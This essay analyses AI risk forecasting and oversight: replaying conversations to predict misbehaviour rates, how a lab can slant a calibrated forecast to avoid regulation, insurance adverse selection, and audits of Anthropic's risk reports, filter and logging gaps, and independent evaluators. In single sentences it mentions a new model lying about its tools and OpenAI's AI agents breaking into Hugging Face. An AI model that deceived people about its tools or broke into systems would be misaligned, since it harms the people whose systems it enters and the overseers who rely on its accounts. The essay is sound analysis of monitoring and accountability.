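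A developer could describe each model by general features, such as size and test scores, so that a new model might resemble a mixture of earlier ones. But a more capable model would probably fall outside the range of the earlier models. Four releases also provide only four examples of how a model's features affect its behaviour, however many conversations each one has.

New uses cause the same problem. A predictor trained on agents that only read files has no data on agents that delete them, and reweighting the old data cannot supply any.

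### How replayed forecasts age

Replaying old conversations through a new model solves part of this problem. It produces new outcomes but keeps the old contexts, so it can measure a change in the model's behaviour but not a change in how people use it. Universal adaptability handles the opposite case, where people's use changes but the model's behaviour doesn't. A lab could combine the two by training a predictor on the replayed conversations and checking it under many possible weightings, though the work described here doesn't test this.

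The evidence suggests that such forecasts soon start to go out of date. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within a single release with how much they changed between releases. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within a release, but the largest changes came between releases. Some of the variation within a release may come from OpenAI updating the model's instructions, so changes in use may not explain all of it.

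The team sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have reduced the error. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 also gave worse forecasts than recent private ones. Age may not be the only reason, since the public data came from people who had accepted free access to older models in exchange for sharing their chats. Replaying the public conversations was still better than chance, predicting correctly 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

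There is little evidence about longer periods. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were for the second and third weeks after release, so they don't show how accurate the method would have been six months later. The method also replays only one reply per conversation, which leaves out how users might adapt to a new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

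These forecasts can be performative too. If a replay shows that a new model often lies about its tools, the developer may fix the problem before release, and the forecast will then look too high. To judge the method fairly, the developer would have to replay the conversations through the corrected model and publish a new forecast.

Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method works when models' capabilities change suddenly. If a new model can make payments, for example, replaying conversations with a model that couldn't will reveal little about how often the new model sends money to the wrong person.

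## How a lab can slant a forecast that passes a calibration test

A lab may also want users to read its forecast in a particular way. Safeguards cost its customers money and can make its product less useful, so suppose the lab wants the regulator to safeguard as few of the 1,000 deployments as possible. It knows that the true risks are 2% for the 500 chat assistants and 10% for the 500 agents, and that the regulator acts only above 5%.

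The lab publishes 5% for all 500 assistants and 300 of the agents, and 10% for the other 200 agents. Without safeguards, the 800 deployments at 5% would have 40 incidents (10 from assistants and 30 from agents), which is 5% of them. The 200 agents at 10% would have 20 incidents, which is 10%. The forecast is therefore perfectly calibrated. The lab couldn't publish 2% for everything, because anyone who counted the incidents would find three times as many as it forecast.

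| | True probabilities | Slanted forecast | Uniform 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments the regulator safeguards | 500 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Regulator's loss | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deployer's loss | 1,250 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Insurer's premiums | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The regulator pays 200 for safeguards and expects 40 incidents at 20 each, for a total expected cost of 1,000. With no forecast beyond the average risk of 6%, it would safeguard everything, which also costs 1,000. The deployer pays 400 to pause the 200 agents and expects to lose 1,000 on the rest, so the forecast saves it 100, compared with the 250 it would have saved with the true probabilities.

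The lab can hide at most 300 agents this way. Each assistant's forecast is 3 points too high and each hidden agent's is 5 points too low, so the errors on 500 assistants offset those on 300 agents. If the regulator acted at exactly 5% instead of doing nothing, the lab could still hide 284 agents by publishing 4.9%.

### Bayesian persuasion

Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender that, before learning the facts, commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver knows the rule, updates its beliefs correctly, and then does what is best for itself. The sender can't lie but can choose how much the receiver learns.

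Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor must report the result of each investigation honestly but can choose how to investigate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone.

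Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this example hold generally, and the lab's forecast has both. First, the receiver is certain to be right when it does what the sender least wants. In the lab's forecast, every deployment at 10% is an agent. Second, a receiver that is uncertain is indifferent between two actions. At 5%, the safeguards cost as much as the expected incident losses they would prevent. The regulator therefore gains nothing, because on the 800 deployments at 5% it saves 800 on safeguards and expects to lose 800 to incidents.

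Receivers sometimes gain from a slanted forecast. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a misaligned AI system that has the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. A person guesses the answers, and the system's objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the answers are independent of each other, the person scores no better than without the system's help. If the answers are related, the person may gain, but never more than half of what full information would add. In one example with six questions, the person's score rises by about 26%.

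### Which forecasts pass the test

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender can commit to a rule and that the receiver knows the rule. A lab's users usually know neither its method nor the true risks. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows that a calibration test can replace this commitment.

In the model, a sender publishes a probability in each period, and the receiver checks the record so far. If the record passes, the receiver acts as if the forecast were correct. If it fails, the sender incurs a penalty. The permitted error shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

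They illustrate the test with rain forecasts in a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. The table shows three forecasters over ten days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry | Rain | Rain | Rain | Rain |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
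| Coarse | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It rains on four of the five days when the truthful forecaster gives 80%, and on three of the five when the coarse forecaster gives 60%. Their lower forecasts also match how often it rains, so both pass the calibration test. The extreme forecaster fails because one of the five days at 100% is dry and one of the five at 0% is wet.

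Jain and Perchet prove that, when outcomes come from a stable random process, the forecasts that can pass the calibration test in the long run are exactly those made by pooling truthful forecasts. For example, the coarse forecaster can produce 60% by pooling two days with a true chance of 80% for every day with a true chance of 20%. To pass the test, the lab therefore can't keep publishing forecasts below 2% or above 10%, and its average forecast must stay at 6%. But it can pool any deployments it likes within those limits.

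If the penalty for failing the test is high enough, a sender who knows the true probabilities can therefore do as well as in Bayesian persuasion, but no better. In the example, the lab's best outcome is to leave 800 deployments without safeguards.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can also pass without knowing the true probabilities. A lab that knew only the average risk could publish 6% for every deployment, but the regulator would then safeguard all 1,000. The lab needs its private knowledge to slant the forecast profitably. Passing the test therefore isn't evidence that a forecaster knows the individual risks or that it reports them.

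A sender may slant a forecast even when it doesn't care which action users take. In another example from Jain and Perchet, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site looking for more information. With suitable weights on the two aims, the platform does best by publishing either 15% or 85%. It publishes the figure nearer the true chance eight times out of nine, which keeps both figures calibrated.

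These papers prove what a self-interested forecaster could do, but none examines whether AI labs do it. A lab may also pool groups for good reasons, such as when a behaviour is too rare to estimate separately for many small groups.

### Removing the reason to pool

The lab gains from pooling because the regulator has a cut-off. If the lab cared only about total premiums, it would have nothing to gain, because the premiums add up to 6,000 under any calibrated forecast. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a sender like the prosecutor can benefit only if the receiver's action isn't a linear function of its beliefs.

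A regulator that can require partial safeguards could use this. Suppose it requires no safeguards at a forecast of 2%, full safeguards at 10%, and a share that rises linearly in between. Under any calibrated forecast, the required safeguards then add up to full safeguards for 500 deployments, so the lab is no worse off publishing the true probabilities. If the lab publishes them, the regulator's loss is 700.

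This works so well only because the example has just two levels of risk. A deployment with a true risk of 6% would get half the safeguards, even though full safeguards would be worth their cost. The regulator would also have to follow its rule even when applying its own 5% cut-off would lead to a different decision.

### Spending a permitted error

Any practical calibration test has to allow some error, because even honest forecasters can be unlucky. If 1,000 deployments each had a true risk of 5%, the expected number of incidents would be 50, but there would be 60 or more about 9% of the time.

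In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a self-interested forecaster should use a limited amount of permitted error, which they mainly measure by the usual expected calibration error. In one of their examples, the user chooses between two actions using a cut-off, as the regulator does. Applying that example to the 1,000 deployments gives the following results.

| Permitted average error | Agents at 5% | Regulator's loss | Deployer's loss | Insurer's premiums |
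|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 6,000 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 1,100 | 1,450 | 5,500 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 5,000 |

With a budget of 0.01, the lab can publish 5% for everything. The regulator then safeguards nothing and does worse than if it had ignored the forecast, and the insurer collects 1,000 less than its expected claims. Each extra 0.001 in the budget lets the lab hide another 20 agents.

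*U-Calibration* (2023) proves a limit on this harm. A user with bounded payoffs who trusts the forecast falls short of their best fixed action by at most four times the calibration error. With a calibration error budget of 0.01, the limit is 0.04. The regulator loses 200 more than it would by always acting, which is 0.01 per deployment after dividing by its largest possible loss of 20.

Feng and Tang also show that a forecaster who cares only about users' actions should make its lowest forecasts too low, its highest too high, and those in the middle exact. The lab gains nothing from errors at the high end, so it understates the risk in its 5% forecasts and leaves its 10% forecasts exact. Neural networks often produce forecasts that are too low at the low end and too high at the high end without anyone intending it, so the pattern alone is poor evidence of manipulation.

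A stricter budget can hurt users. Feng and Tang construct a case in which the user does better when the forecaster is allowed some calibration error than when the forecast must be perfectly calibrated. But in the three-user example, every increase in the budget hurts all three users.

### Slanting against several users at once

The lab's first slanted forecast targets only the regulator, and the deployer still gets some benefit from it. A lab can also slant a forecast against many users at once. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a weaker test than full calibration. The test, *decision calibration*, requires the average forecast to match the average outcome among the cases in which a given user takes a given action. For the regulator and the deployer, this means checking the average forecast in four groups: deployments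 with safeguards, deployments without them, deployments that the deployer pauses, and deployments that it keeps running.

Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from past cases which forecast serves the sender best among those that pass these checks. Like some methods for training omnipredictors, it is a game in which one player adjusts the predictor and the other looks for the check it fails worst. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of users, so having many users gives little protection against a slanted forecast. With a single user, the sender does nearly as well as a Bayesian persuader who knows the true distribution and chooses from the same set of predictors. The paper's own examples are benign. In one, a utility company issues forecasts of grid strain to encourage people to save energy.

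Suppose the lab dislikes pauses as much as safeguards. The calibrated forecast that suits it best then gives 5% to about 667 deployments and 8% to the other 333. The 5% group has three agents for every five assistants, and the 8% group has three agents for every assistant. The regulator safeguards 333 deployments and loses 1,000. If the deployer does nothing at exactly 8%, it pauses none and loses 1,500. Neither user does better than it would with no forecast.

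To do this, the lab must know the users' cut-offs quite precisely. In an example from Tang and colleagues, moving every forecast from just below a user's cut-off to just above it reduces the sender's payoff from its maximum to zero. A lab that thought the regulator's cut-off was equally likely to be 4% or 5% would do best to publish 4% for the assistants and only about 167 agents. If the cut-off were 5%, the regulator would then lose about 867 instead of 1,000.

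If a lab asked users for their cut-offs in advance, as suggested earlier, it could promise each of them a good forecast, but a lab with its own interests would also learn where to pool. Insurers and deployers can keep their cut-offs private, but regulators usually have to publish their rules.

### Safe customers leave the insurer

Insurers call calibrated pricing *autocalibration*, which means that customers who pay a given premium have expected claims equal, on average, to that premium. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) recommends this partly because it helps prevent *adverse selection*, in which safer customers leave because they are paying too much and riskier ones stay.

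The lab's forecast passes this test too. The 800 customers at 5% pay 4,000 in total, which equals their expected claims. But each assistant pays 5 for cover worth 2, and each hidden agent pays 5 for cover worth 10, so the assistants subsidise the agents by 1,500 in total. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) notes that there are typically many autocalibrated ways to price the same risks.

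If the assistants decline the price, the 300 agents still priced at 5% pay 1,500 in total, against expected claims of 3,000. The insurer can stop the loss by charging each agent 10, but it has lost half its customers. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, describes the same process with smokers and non-smokers, where the non-smokers leave for an insurer that offers them a lower price. The process stops after one step when there are only two levels of risk, but with many levels each price rise can drive out the safest remaining customers, which actuaries call a death spiral.

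The assistants' operators will leave only if they know that the assistants are safer than their price suggests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates the risk of adverse selection for AI agents as high because customers know much more than insurers. For example, two voice agents that give financial advice may look alike even though only one has good output filters and human oversight. The company with the better safeguards has reason to refuse an average price and to show the insurer why it should pay less.

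### What calibration still guarantees

Jain and Perchet show that calibration's basic guarantee still holds when the forecaster is self-interested, so a user who trusts the calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as with any fixed action. The regulator's loss of 1,000 equals that of its best fixed action, and the deployer's loss of 1,400 is lower than the 1,500 from its best fixed action.

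Users who suspect a slant can't do better by discounting the numbers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that a forecast must be calibrated for this to hold for every possible decision. If the regulator distrusted the lab and began acting at 4%, it would safeguard all 1,000 deployments and still lose 1,000.

Decision calibration gives a similar assurance. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a user who sees only the forecast and wants the best worst-case result consistent with these checks should act as if the forecast were correct. One forecast can give several users this assurance at once.

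A receiver may do worse by learning from experience than by relying on the test. Jain and Perchet consider a receiver who ignores the stated probabilities and responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after that forecast in the past. Many standard learning algorithms behave roughly like this. In one example, the sender uses a low and a high forecast honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them. The receiver keeps responding to the old meanings until its averages catch up. The sender averages about 2.5 per period, compared with 2 under the calibration test. With the same payoffs, the receiver averages 5, which is no better than having no information. Honest forecasts would have given it 6.4.

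These are good reasons to require calibration, but they compare the user's losses only with those of other rules that use the published forecast. The regulator would still have lost 300 less with the true probabilities. A better measure of calibration can't detect that difference, because the slanted forecast is calibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) lists as a minimum requirement that the measured error should vanish for every calibrated predictor. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honest forecasting the sender's best choice.

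### Checking agents separately

Anyone who can tell agents from assistants can expose this slant. The forecasts average 7% for agents, whose true risk is 10%, and 5% for assistants, whose true risk is 2%. An auditor who looked only at the 300 agents without safeguards would expect 15 incidents and find about 30, far more than chance would plausibly explain.

Okoroafor and colleagues combine this test, called multiaccuracy, with a form of calibration to train omnipredictors. Each group is half of all cases and its average forecast is wrong by 3 percentage points, so the slanted forecast's multiaccuracy error is 0.015. Multiplying this error by the cost of an incident, 20, gives 0.30, which is the most the regulator can lose per deployment beyond its loss under the rule "act on agents only". The lab's slant makes the regulator lose the full 0.30.

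On the scale from 0 to 1, the regulator's shortfall against this rule is 0.015 and the deployer's is 0.006. The slanted forecast would therefore satisfy an omniprediction guarantee with an ε of 0.02, just as the uniform 6% does. It would fail a guarantee with an ε of 0.01, but only because the regulator's shortfall exceeds that limit.

A group test also can't use information that only the lab has. Suppose the lab's internal tests show that 300 of the agents are harmless and the other 200 each have a 25% risk. The average is still 10%, and nobody outside the lab can tell the two kinds apart. The lab publishes an honest 2% for the assistants, 5% for the 300 harmless agents and 75 of the dangerous ones, and 25% for the remaining 125 dangerous agents.

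This forecast is calibrated within each group, agents and assistants. The regulator pays 125 for safeguards and expects to lose 375 on the agents forecast at 5% and 200 on the assistants, for a total of 700. It could have had the same total by ignoring the forecast and safeguarding every agent. With honest forecasts, it would have safeguarded only the 200 dangerous agents, for a total of 400.

Feng and Tang suggest studying forecasters who must be calibrated within groups, and they expect some of their own algorithms to work in that setting. Another option is to pay the lab for accuracy, but this can conflict with using the forecast to decide what to allow. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves that when someone earns money both for an accurate report and for the approval it leads to, an approval rule that perfectly separates good cases from bad ones makes some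 exaggeration profitable.

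## What the lab controls, and how outsiders can check it

An auditor who examines agents and chat assistants separately can expose a slanted forecast, but only if the underlying data are sound. The theorems take as given the cases, the labels that record what happened in them, and the benchmark class. In practice a lab may choose all three, so it can get a valid guarantee about the wrong thing.

### Cases, labels and benchmark rules

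Suppose a person approves every command for half of the 500 agents, and these have a 4% risk. The other half run unsupervised and have a 16% risk, so the average is still 10%. The lab has records only for the supervised agents, perhaps because the other customers opted out of logging, and it publishes 4% for all agents. Within the lab's data this forecast is exactly right, and no benchmark rule can beat it. The regulator acts only above 5%, so it safeguards nothing and expects 60 incidents and a loss of 1,200. With records for every agent, it would have spent 250 to safeguard the unsupervised ones and expected to lose 400 on everything else, for a total of 650.

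Labels can mislead in the same way. Suppose the lab counts an incident only if the customer reports it within 30 days, and customers report only half of the agents' incidents in that time. The lab forecasts 5% for agents and records 25 incidents among 500. The forecast stays calibrated every year, and more data would only make the lab more confident in it. The regulator therefore does nothing, and its expected loss is again 1,200.

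A lab can also change a definition between forecasts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in August. The old wording covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new definition may well be more useful, but nobody can use a "no" under it to score a forecast made under the old wording.

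A lab can make the benchmark class look impressive more easily than the other two. It could include thousands of rules based on a customer's country, industry and size, but none that uses the type of deployment. If half the deployments in each of these groups are agents, every group has a 6% risk. The uniform 6% forecast is right in every group and matches the best rule in the class, with an error of zero. The regulator's cost is still 1,000, when it could have been 700. A lab could get the same result by leaving the type of deployment out of the context.

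### Sixteen answers to one question

Such choices affected Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

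METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have chosen the same answer. A user with a threshold of 1% therefore can't tell from the responses whether to act, however many staff take part. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

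Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR also prepared an updated review without this objection, because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

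The selective follow-up may matter more than the missing response. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and classed the problem as minor. But following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk corrects mistakes in one direction, even if the follow-up is neutral. If two of the other 11 had misread the question and would have raised their answers on reflection, nobody would have found out.

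METR also thought the survey's framing might encourage reassuring answers. Staff read in the introduction that the results were a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Whatever the framing, METR doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because it had seen in its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

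The question was also too narrow, because progress could accelerate dangerously without any model fully replacing a researcher. This could happen if AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, and even a perfect forecast of full replacement would not cover that risk.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

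METR's reasoning shows why checking outcomes isn't enough. The rating looked right in May, but some of the evidence for it came only after the model's release, so its apparent accuracy doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. The next rating based on such a survey could be wrong.

### Traffic that nobody was watching

A lab can also leave out cases by accident. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the replies. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so reviewers later had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the conversations.

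Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open, and the report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. In August the company revised its February estimate from "very low" to "low". More data from the filtered traffic couldn't have corrected the original estimate, because the problem was in traffic that the assessment had left out.

Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent through the platforms in that period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

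The sample of 30 is fairly weak evidence. Assuming it came from the 378 flagged transcripts, there would have been about a 5% chance of drawing 30 clean ones even if 35 of the 378 were concerning. Even a transcript that came from red-teaming wasn't necessarily harmless, because Anthropic acknowledges that a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The check also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

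Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist, which is a good reason to raise an estimate even when no harm has been found. In April, an outside tip led the company to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

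Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the August report's section on misalignment, and gave it access to internal messages and documents. The review described the section as largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms and calling them fair, but the company trained the reviewer and decided what it could read, and outsiders still can't see the redacted incident.

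### What an outside evaluator depends on

Outside evaluators are more independent, but they may still rely on the lab for access, permission to publish, or money. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review and, because the process was a pilot, veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, which offered some protection because people would have noticed if none appeared.

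In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is sensible, but an evaluator that needs inside access still depends on the company for that access.

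Evaluators also need lab staff who can talk to them. In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

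Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI gave no further details, so the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, other staff may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, and the researchers said they feared that staff would also be more cautious about disagreeing openly on safety.

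Bond ratings provide some evidence about the effect of money. In the early 1970s, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of corporate bonds, while Moody's charged the companies that issued them. In 1974 S&P began charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after this change. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but after the change they rose until the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit.

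The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that S&P was just rating better bonds after 1974, but something else about S&P may have changed at the same time. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate. The analogy to AI is loose, because a rating agency judges other companies' debt while a lab forecasts the harm from its own products. An evaluator whom the lab pays is a closer parallel, and the study is a reason to worry about such evaluators.

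### Why paying for accuracy may fail

Another approach is to leave the forecasting to the lab but penalise it for inaccuracy. Suppose the lab pays s(y − r)² for each deployment, where r is its published forecast, y is 1 if there is an incident and 0 if not, and s sets the scale of the penalty. If the true risk is p, the expected penalty is

s(p − r)² + sp(1 − p)

This is the expected Brier score multiplied by s, so a lab with no other interests does best by publishing r = p. But suppose it also gains a benefit B from any forecast that is no higher than the regulator's threshold, t. When the true risk is above t, publishing t instead of p adds s(p − t)² to the expected penalty, so the lab gains from doing so whenever

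B > s(p − t)²

For an agent with a 10% risk and a regulator with a 5% threshold, (p − t)² is 0.0025. The scale s therefore has to be at least 400B. If avoiding safeguards on one agent is worth 2 to the lab, s must be at least 800, which leads to these penalties:

| Forecast for an agent | Penalty if there is an incident | Penalty if there is none | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 10% | 648 | 8 | 72 |
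| Slanted 5% | 722 | 2 | 74 |

Forecasting honestly lowers the lab's average penalty by 2, which exactly cancels the benefit of slanting. But removing an incentive worth only 2 exposes the lab to a possible penalty of several hundred. A fixed payment of 72 per agent could offset the average penalty without changing the lab's incentives, but the penalty would still depend partly on luck. Across 500 agents, chance alone would typically move an honest lab's total penalty by about 4,300 in either direction, while slanting all 500 forecasts would gain it only 1,000.

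A worse problem is that this penalty depends on the labels. If an agent's honest forecast is 10% and an incident goes unrecorded, the lab saves 640, which is 320 times what it could gain by slanting the forecast. The penalty also gives the lab a reason to prevent incidents, which is welcome, but a regulator shouldn't use it if the lab keeps the records.

No fixed penalty can protect every case, either. If the true risk is 6%, s has to be at least 10,000B, and the required s grows without limit as the risk approaches the threshold. This is a simple instance of Lovén and Tarkoma's result that a sharp approval rule always rewards some exaggeration. But the harm also shrinks near the threshold. The regulator loses 1 by leaving an agent with a 10% risk unprotected, but only 0.20 if the risk is 6%. With s at 40,000B, the lab would gain only by hiding risks between 5% and 5.5%, and the regulator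 would lose at most 0.10 per deployment.

A calibration test makes the penalty more effective. To hide 300 agents at 5% and remain calibrated, the lab had to raise the forecasts for 500 chat assistants from 2% to 5%, and it would be penalized for those errors too. This slant would raise its expected penalties by 1.2s in total and bring a benefit of 300B, so a scale of s = 250B is enough to deter it.

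The choice of penalty matters far more for rare harms. If a harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the user's threshold is 1 in 100,000, the scale must be about 120 million times B for the quadratic penalty and about 7,000 times B for a penalty based on log loss. Even the log-loss penalty may be more than a lab can pay after a catastrophe, and a lab that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care about a further penalty.

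### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can test a forecast without paying the lab. Suppose the lab forecasts a 5% risk for a group of agents and the auditor suspects that the true risk is 10%. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest lab and at least an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. The auditor then needs about 150 cases, according to the standard approximation.

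The exact answer is slightly higher, because incidents come in whole numbers. With 169 agents, the auditor would reject the forecast after 14 or more incidents. An honest lab would then fail the test 4.5% of the time, and a lab whose agents really had a 10% risk would fail 81% of the time.

This number is manageable, but it rises quickly as the error shrinks. It also rises when the auditor tests many groups, because some will look suspicious by chance. With 20 honest forecasts and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The last column of the table uses a stricter test that keeps this overall chance to about 5%. All figures are approximate.

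| True risk when the forecast is 5% | Cases for one group | Cases per group when testing 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 300 |
| 7% | 820 | 1,700 |
| 6% | 3,100 | 6,600 |

These calculations assume that cases fail independently. If many agents share a fault, the auditor needs more agents. The agents also have to run without safeguards, or the auditor will measure a different risk.

The auditor's choice of cases matters even more. The slanted forecast would usually pass an audit of 169 deployments drawn at random from the 800 it put at 5%, but it would usually fail if all 169 were agents.

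### Taking the choices away from the lab

The most valuable change would probably be for someone other than the lab to keep the record of outcomes, because every other check relies on it. An insurer already has its own record of claims, and an independent body could collect incident reports directly from customers. If that body also used the lab's logs, it would need to compare the number of conversations the lab had served with the number in its monitoring records, because the logs could be incomplete. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nothing in the logs would have looked wrong, but the comparison would have made the millions of missing records hard to overlook.

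Labs should also register their forecasts before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, so that they can't adjust the forecasts to fit the outcomes. The registration has to include the definition of an incident and the cases the forecast covers, or the lab could make a bad forecast look accurate by changing either one later. The register should also show every forecast, because a lab that submitted ten and cited only the best would look more accurate than it was. But registration doesn't prevent deliberate slanting, because a lab can slant a forecast before registering it. The lab that hid 300 agents knew their true risk before any incidents occurred.

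Auditors can detect that kind of slant by choosing the groups themselves, preferably after the lab has registered its forecasts. If the lab knows the groups in advance, it can make its average forecast correct for each group while pooling cases within it.

An auditor would need to see the lab's internal test results to catch the lab that used them to hide 75 dangerous agents. The auditor could then check the dangerous agents forecast at 5%, and 16 of them would be enough to distinguish a 5% risk from their true risk of 25%. This is a strong argument for giving auditors access similar to an employee's.

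To check any group, the auditor needs a forecast for each context, and so do users with different cut-offs. But publishing all these forecasts could show attackers which deployments are weakest or reveal information about customers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls for independent evaluation and for tiered disclosure, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. For example, the public might see forecasts for broad types of deployment while an auditor sees the forecast for every context.

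Rival forecasters would help the auditor choose which agents to check. If the lab forecasts 5% for some agents and a rival forecasts 10%, the auditor can sample those agents first. The lab can also add the rival's forecasts to its benchmark class.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards this. It is a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR develops none of their models. But rivals who depend on a lab's information may repeat its mistakes. For example, Anthropic's February account of its filters omitted the feedback platforms, so anyone who relied on it would have missed them too.

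A government could go further by licensing verifiers and assigning them to labs. Labs then couldn't choose a lenient verifier, and the licence could guarantee access and forbid vetoes. A levy on all labs could pay for the work, so no verifier's income would depend on pleasing the company it was checking. Some of the necessary powers already exist within companies. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

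Licensing would achieve little without a standard to check against. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 leave most details of how to assess these risks undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and experts disagree about what they are. Under a standard that vague, a verifier could honestly certify the uniform 6% forecast as calibrated. The standard would have to specify which incidents count, which deployments the forecast covers, which groups and benchmark rules the verifier will use, and how large an error to allow.
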